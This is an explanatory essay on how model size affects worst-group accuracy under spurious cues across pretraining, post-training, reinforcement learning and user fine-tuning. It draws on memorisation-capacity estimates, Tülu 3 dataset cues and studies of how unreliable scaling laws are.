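Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their time, in several stages, and whether size helps or hurts worst-group accuracy depends on conditions that differ between stages. Larger models did worse when they were trained with reweighting until they perfectly fit very uneven data with an easy cue, as in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. Larger models could do better when they started from good pretrained features and the data were suitably balanced.

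The table applies these conditions to each stage. It is an inference from published figures, mostly for the open Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 models, not a measurement of worst-group accuracy.

| Stage | Can the model fit all its data? | Exceptions to a misleading cue | Closest earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No, for Llama 3.1 | Often many, though a small share | ERM below the interpolation threshold |
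| Supervised post-training | It has the room, but few passes | Few or none for narrow cues | Fine-tuning with a group missing |
| Reinforcement learning | Unclear, since it writes its own answers | Depends on the prompts | None |
| Fine-tuning by users | Easily | Often few | Waterbirds and CelebA with pretrained networks |

### Pretraining: too much text to memorise

A language model interpolates its pretraining text if it predicts every token correctly from the tokens before it. Whether it has the capacity to do so depends on the number of tokens per parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and their pretraining corpus has about 15 trillion tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The largest model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so it went through the corpus about once.

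To estimate how much a parameter can store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens. Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. For *N* sequences of *S* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, the number of bits memorised is

$$M = N S \log_2 V + \log_2 P(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

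where the first term is the information in the data and the second, which is negative, subtracts what the model still can't predict. As the datasets grew, *M* rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Applied to Llama 3.1, that figure gives:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Storage capacity | Capacity per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,875 | 29 billion bits | 0.002 bits |
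| 70B | 214 | 252 billion bits | 0.017 bits |
| 405B | 39 | 1,458 billion bits | 0.093 bits |

To interpolate its training data, a model would have to store whatever its general knowledge of language doesn't predict. The 405B model has room for only 0.093 bits per token, so its general knowledge would have to give the correct next token a typical probability of about 94%. For the 8B model, that probability would have to be 99.9%. Ordinary text is far less predictable than that. If general knowledge left 2 bits per token unexplained, a figure assumed for illustration, the 405B model could store about 5% of that information and the 8B model about 0.1%.

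Larger models trained on the same text are therefore closer to interpolation, but all three are still far from it. Morris and colleagues write that all contemporary language models have at least 100 training tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B is an exception, with 39.

### How firm is the capacity figure?

The estimate of 3.6 bits comes from models thousands of times smaller than Llama, and other estimates are lower. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits using much the same test on another family of small transformers. Either value would put Llama even further from interpolation.

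*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts, such as "Paris, capital of, France". For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width. They conclude that language models may hold much more knowledge than earlier estimates suggest.

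However, their parameter count leaves out the *embedding table*, which has a row of numbers for every entity and relation. The table grew with the number of facts in these experiments, so the total parameter count still grew at least in proportion to the facts. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and can't gain storage in this way. A parameter stored in 16 bits also can't hold more than 16 bits of information, so Llama 3.1 405B would have room for at most 0.42 bits per training token.

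Capacity may also depend on a network's shape. When Basareh and colleagues kept the width at 8 and added layers, capacity grew less than in proportion to depth. In one of the curves that fit their data, doubling the layers increases capacity by about 57%. Morris and colleagues saw no such loss between one and eight layers, where capacity averaged 3.3 to 3.8 bits per parameter at each depth. Basareh and colleagues used a fixed training budget and required perfect recall, which may explain the difference.

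These capacities are also upper limits, which a model reaches only after seeing each fact many times. According to Basareh and colleagues, an earlier group measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about one pass through its corpus.

### Does pretraining escape the 2020 problem?

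The 2020 explanation depends on a model having enough capacity to follow the cue and memorise every exception. Llama doesn't have that capacity for its pretraining corpus as a whole. Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text and found that performance on new text began to improve once the data exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model that can no longer memorise each passage has to share information between passages. With enough training text, the models could complete training passages word for word no more often than unseen passages.

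Pretraining also uses a different objective. It minimises the average loss, as ERM does, and in experiments from 2020, larger ERM models did no worse on rare groups than small ones.

Frontier pretraining data also contain far more exceptions to a misleading cue than Waterbirds does. If a cue appeared once in every million tokens and pointed the wrong way 1% of the time, 15.6 trillion tokens would contain about 156,000 exceptions, compared with 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. If larger pretrained models learn more from exceptions, as they seem to, size should help here.

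Meta also removed some of the imbalance by deleting lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents and reducing the share of topics over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. This resembles subsampling, but it balances topics rather than groups, so a corpus with the right proportions of code and mathematics can still contain a cue that predicts the answer 99% of the time.

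The strongest objection is that a model that can't memorise everything may still memorise one small group. Storing 10,000 exceptions of 100 tokens each, at 2 bits per token, would take 2 million bits, or about 0.00014% of the 405B model's capacity. Average figures can't rule out memorisation on this scale, though training on the text only once makes it less likely, at least for passages without close copies elsewhere.

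Size clearly helps models learn rare facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions sorted into seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 7 points of accuracy on the best-known facts and about 30 points on the fourth level. But learning rare facts differs from learning to classify a minority group, because a model can memorise a museum's founding year and reuse it to answer later questions, while memorising one photograph of a mallard in a forest doesn't help it classify the next.

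### The closed models might be closer

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the largest closed models of 2026 may have many more parameters. Li notes that their developers do not disclose parameter counts, and estimates them from how many questions about obscure facts each model answers correctly. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

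A model of 4.7 trillion parameters trained on Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens could store about 1.1 bits per token, nearly 12 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. If text leaves about 2 bits per token unexplained, that is more than half of what the model would need to interpolate. To match the 405B model's ratio of tokens to parameters, OpenAI would have needed about 180 trillion tokens. So frontier pretraining is far from interpolation only if developers have increased their data roughly in proportion to model size, and Li's method does not estimate how much data was used.

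The size estimates are too rough to use in a plot of worst-group accuracy against model size. Those above a trillion parameters are based on only two open models of known size. The estimates are also too low for models that decline to answer. For successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, they are 892 billion parameters (4.5), 1.3 trillion (4.6), 538 billion (4.7) and 236 billion (4.8), and Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals.

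Even a disclosed parameter count can be ambiguous. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some blocks of its parameters for each token, so it has a total size and a smaller active size. Li found that total size predicted factual knowledge better, explaining 67% of the variation between such models, while active size explained 41%. Total size is therefore probably the better measure of a model's capacity to memorise.

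### Supervised post-training: small sets and narrow cues

The proportions reverse after pretraining, when models have far more parameters than training examples. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the Llama 3.1 models on about 940,000 supervised examples. The 8B model therefore has about 8,500 parameters per example, and the 405B model has about 431,000. A ResNet50 has about 4,900 parameters per photograph on Waterbirds.

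But these examples are much longer than a bird's label, which carries at most one bit. If the average answer had 500 tokens, with 2 bits each to store, the whole set would contain about 940 million bits. Both numbers are assumptions, but the margins are wide:

| Model | Parameters per example | Share of storage capacity needed to memorise the set |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8,500 | 3.3% |
| 70B | 74,000 | 0.4% |
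| 405B | 431,000 | 0.06% |

The older rule of thumb for interpolation, that a model needs as many parameters as examples times classes, gives the opposite answer, but it greatly overestimates what transformers need. If each of 100,000 possible tokens counts as a class, the rule requires 47 trillion parameters for 470 million tokens of answers. One of Morris and colleagues' models, with 6.9 million parameters, stored about 25 million bits of random text, equivalent to 2.3 million tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. The rule would have required 4.7 billion parameters.

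A model large enough to memorise its post-training set doesn't necessarily do so. Supervised post-training usually lasts only a few passes over the data, and the largest BERT in the balancing experiments had not quite fitted MultiNLI after 20. What a model learned in pretraining may also take up most of its capacity. Measuring training accuracy on each source dataset at each model size would show whether the models interpolate.

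The imbalance, on the other hand, is at least as severe as in 2020. Murray and colleagues, who traced misplaced behaviour in Tülu 3 to its training data, give figures for several cues:

- The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code.
- In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. About 65% of its answers call a Python algebra library, which Tülu 3 can't actually run.
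- Just 220 prompts teach the model that the institute Ai2 made it. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

The 85% in the first case is close to the 90% majority share in the 2020 simulation. A model can also detect these cues, such as a word or a dollar sign, more easily than it can work out what the user needs.

Supervised post-training still differs from the 2020 experiments in two ways that matter for the effect of model size. It starts from a pretrained model that often already knows the right answer, and developers don't usually reweight by group, partly because nobody has listed the groups. Some cues also have no exceptions for a large model to memorise, so the 2020 mechanism can't apply to them.

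Some cues do have exceptions. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 300 times outside that coding dataset, and a larger model could either memorise those examples or learn from them that formal language doesn't mean code. The pretraining results suggest the second outcome, but Murray and colleagues tested adding balancing examples on only one size of model.

Upsampling can also restore something like the 2020 objective. Meta ended Llama's pretraining with *annealing*, gradually lowering the learning rate while giving extra weight to high-quality data in selected subjects. When Meta tested this on the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, the 8B model's validation scores rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, while the 405B model's gains were negligible. The larger model apparently had less to learn from the repeated examples. Meta left those training sets out of the final version, and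 it reports average scores, so the effect on rare kinds of problem is unknown.

### Reinforcement learning: weak signals from failures

After supervised training, Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 to prefer the better of two answers. They then used reinforcement learning that rewards an answer only if an automatic check confirms it is correct. In this last stage the model generates its own attempts, so there is no fixed text to interpolate, but it could still memorise the final answer to a particular prompt.

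Exceptions also affect training differently. Suppose that the model answers a certain kind of prompt correctly with probability *p*, controlled by a single adjustable score *z*, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Supervised training lowers the loss −ln *p*, while reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, which is *p* itself. How strongly each one pushes on *z* is

$$\left|\frac{d(-\ln p)}{dz}\right| = 1-p, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

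Reinforcement learning is slow to correct a model that almost always follows a misleading cue, because the model rarely produces the correct attempt that would earn a reward. When the model is right 1% of the time, reinforcement learning pushes it toward the correct answer with a strength of 0.0099, a hundredth of the 0.99 in supervised training. If a larger model were right 20% of the time, the push from reinforcement learning would be 0.16, about 16 times as strong. This simple calculation suggests that size could help at this stage, provided that the larger model starts out less dependent on the cue. Real reinforcement learning is much more complicated, and no experiment described so far has tested the prediction.

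One observation does fit, which is that Tülu 3 used the algebra library 50% more often when Murray and colleagues added LaTeX formatting to ordinary maths problems. Its accuracy fell because it invented the library's output. The model kept this habit after reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though the habit led to wrong answers and therefore lower rewards. But the researchers describe their evidence on reinforcement learning as preliminary, and their experiments on changing the data did not include a full reinforcement learning stage.

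Comparisons between sizes are also harder to interpret after these stages. Lambert and colleagues released a separate set of preference data for each size of Tülu 3, so the sizes are trained on different data from that point on. Meta used its 405B model to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training, so comparing the finished models is a poor test of the effect of size alone.

Tülu 3 405B's published scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, are averages, so they don't show how accuracy changed on uncommon kinds of problem. The model scored 63.4% after supervised training, 59.9% after preference training and 67.3% after reinforcement learning.

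### Fine-tuning by users

Fine-tuning a finished model on a company's or hospital's own records comes closest to the conditions studied in 2020. With 5,000 records and a yes-or-no answer for each, an 8B model would have 1.6 million parameters per record and could fit every answer after a modest number of passes. The records are likely to be spread unevenly across groups, and the user may not know which cues they contain.

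When a user fine-tunes a frontier model, the model starts from strong pretrained features, so the effect of model size on worst-group accuracy should depend on how the user balances the records and trains the model, as it did for image networks. A user who can't change the developer's training method can still subsample the records before training.

The mix of fine-tuning data can also hurt performance on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues varied the share of pictures with misleading cues in the fine-tuning set from 0% to 100%, filling the rest with ordinary questions. As the share rose, their 11B and 7B models got better at such pictures but worse at ordinary questions. The two models come from different families and are close in size, so they don't show whether a much larger model would face a milder trade-off.

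### Why small-model curves can't simply be extended

Llama 3.1 405B has about 4,600 times as many parameters as the largest network in the class-balanced image experiments, which had 87.7 million. Extending a curve that far assumes that the same relationship continues to hold, an assumption that often fails even for average accuracy.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked again at 46 language tasks from an earlier study of scaling. Researchers would like to predict a large model's score *y* on a task from *x*, a measure of how badly the model predicts held-out text, with a formula such as

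$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

They would fit *a*, *b* and *c* on small models and then use them to predict the score of a larger one. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed such a line closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

The trend could also change with details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, one set of models showed a rise and fall, while another set, trained partly on the same text but tested with more answer choices, improved smoothly. On a reading test, Lourie and colleagues found no trend among models that were too similar in how well they predicted text, and a clearer one in the set with a wider range. The choice of held-out text also mattered. On a conversational question-answering test, one pretraining corpus looked better than another when the researchers measured *x* on web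 pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

Worst-group accuracy is harder still to predict, because it is noisier than the average and can change sharply while the average barely moves.

The accuracy of Google's PaLM models on Hindsight Neglect, the betting task, fell and then recovered as the models got larger, so the trend across the smallest models did not predict the accuracy of a larger one. A straight line through the scores of the two smallest models, with each eightfold increase in size as one step, predicts about −7% at 62 billion parameters, but the actual score was 44.8%.

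The 2020 curves carry the same risk, because measurements on one side of the interpolation threshold are a poor guide to the other. Llama's pretraining is on the small-model side despite the model's 405 billion parameters, but a user's fine-tuning run on the same model may be far on the other side.

Lourie and colleagues note that their data come from only two earlier projects, which may share biases, and that better techniques could make such predictions more reliable. For now, they advise researchers to check that a trend exists in their own setting before relying on it.
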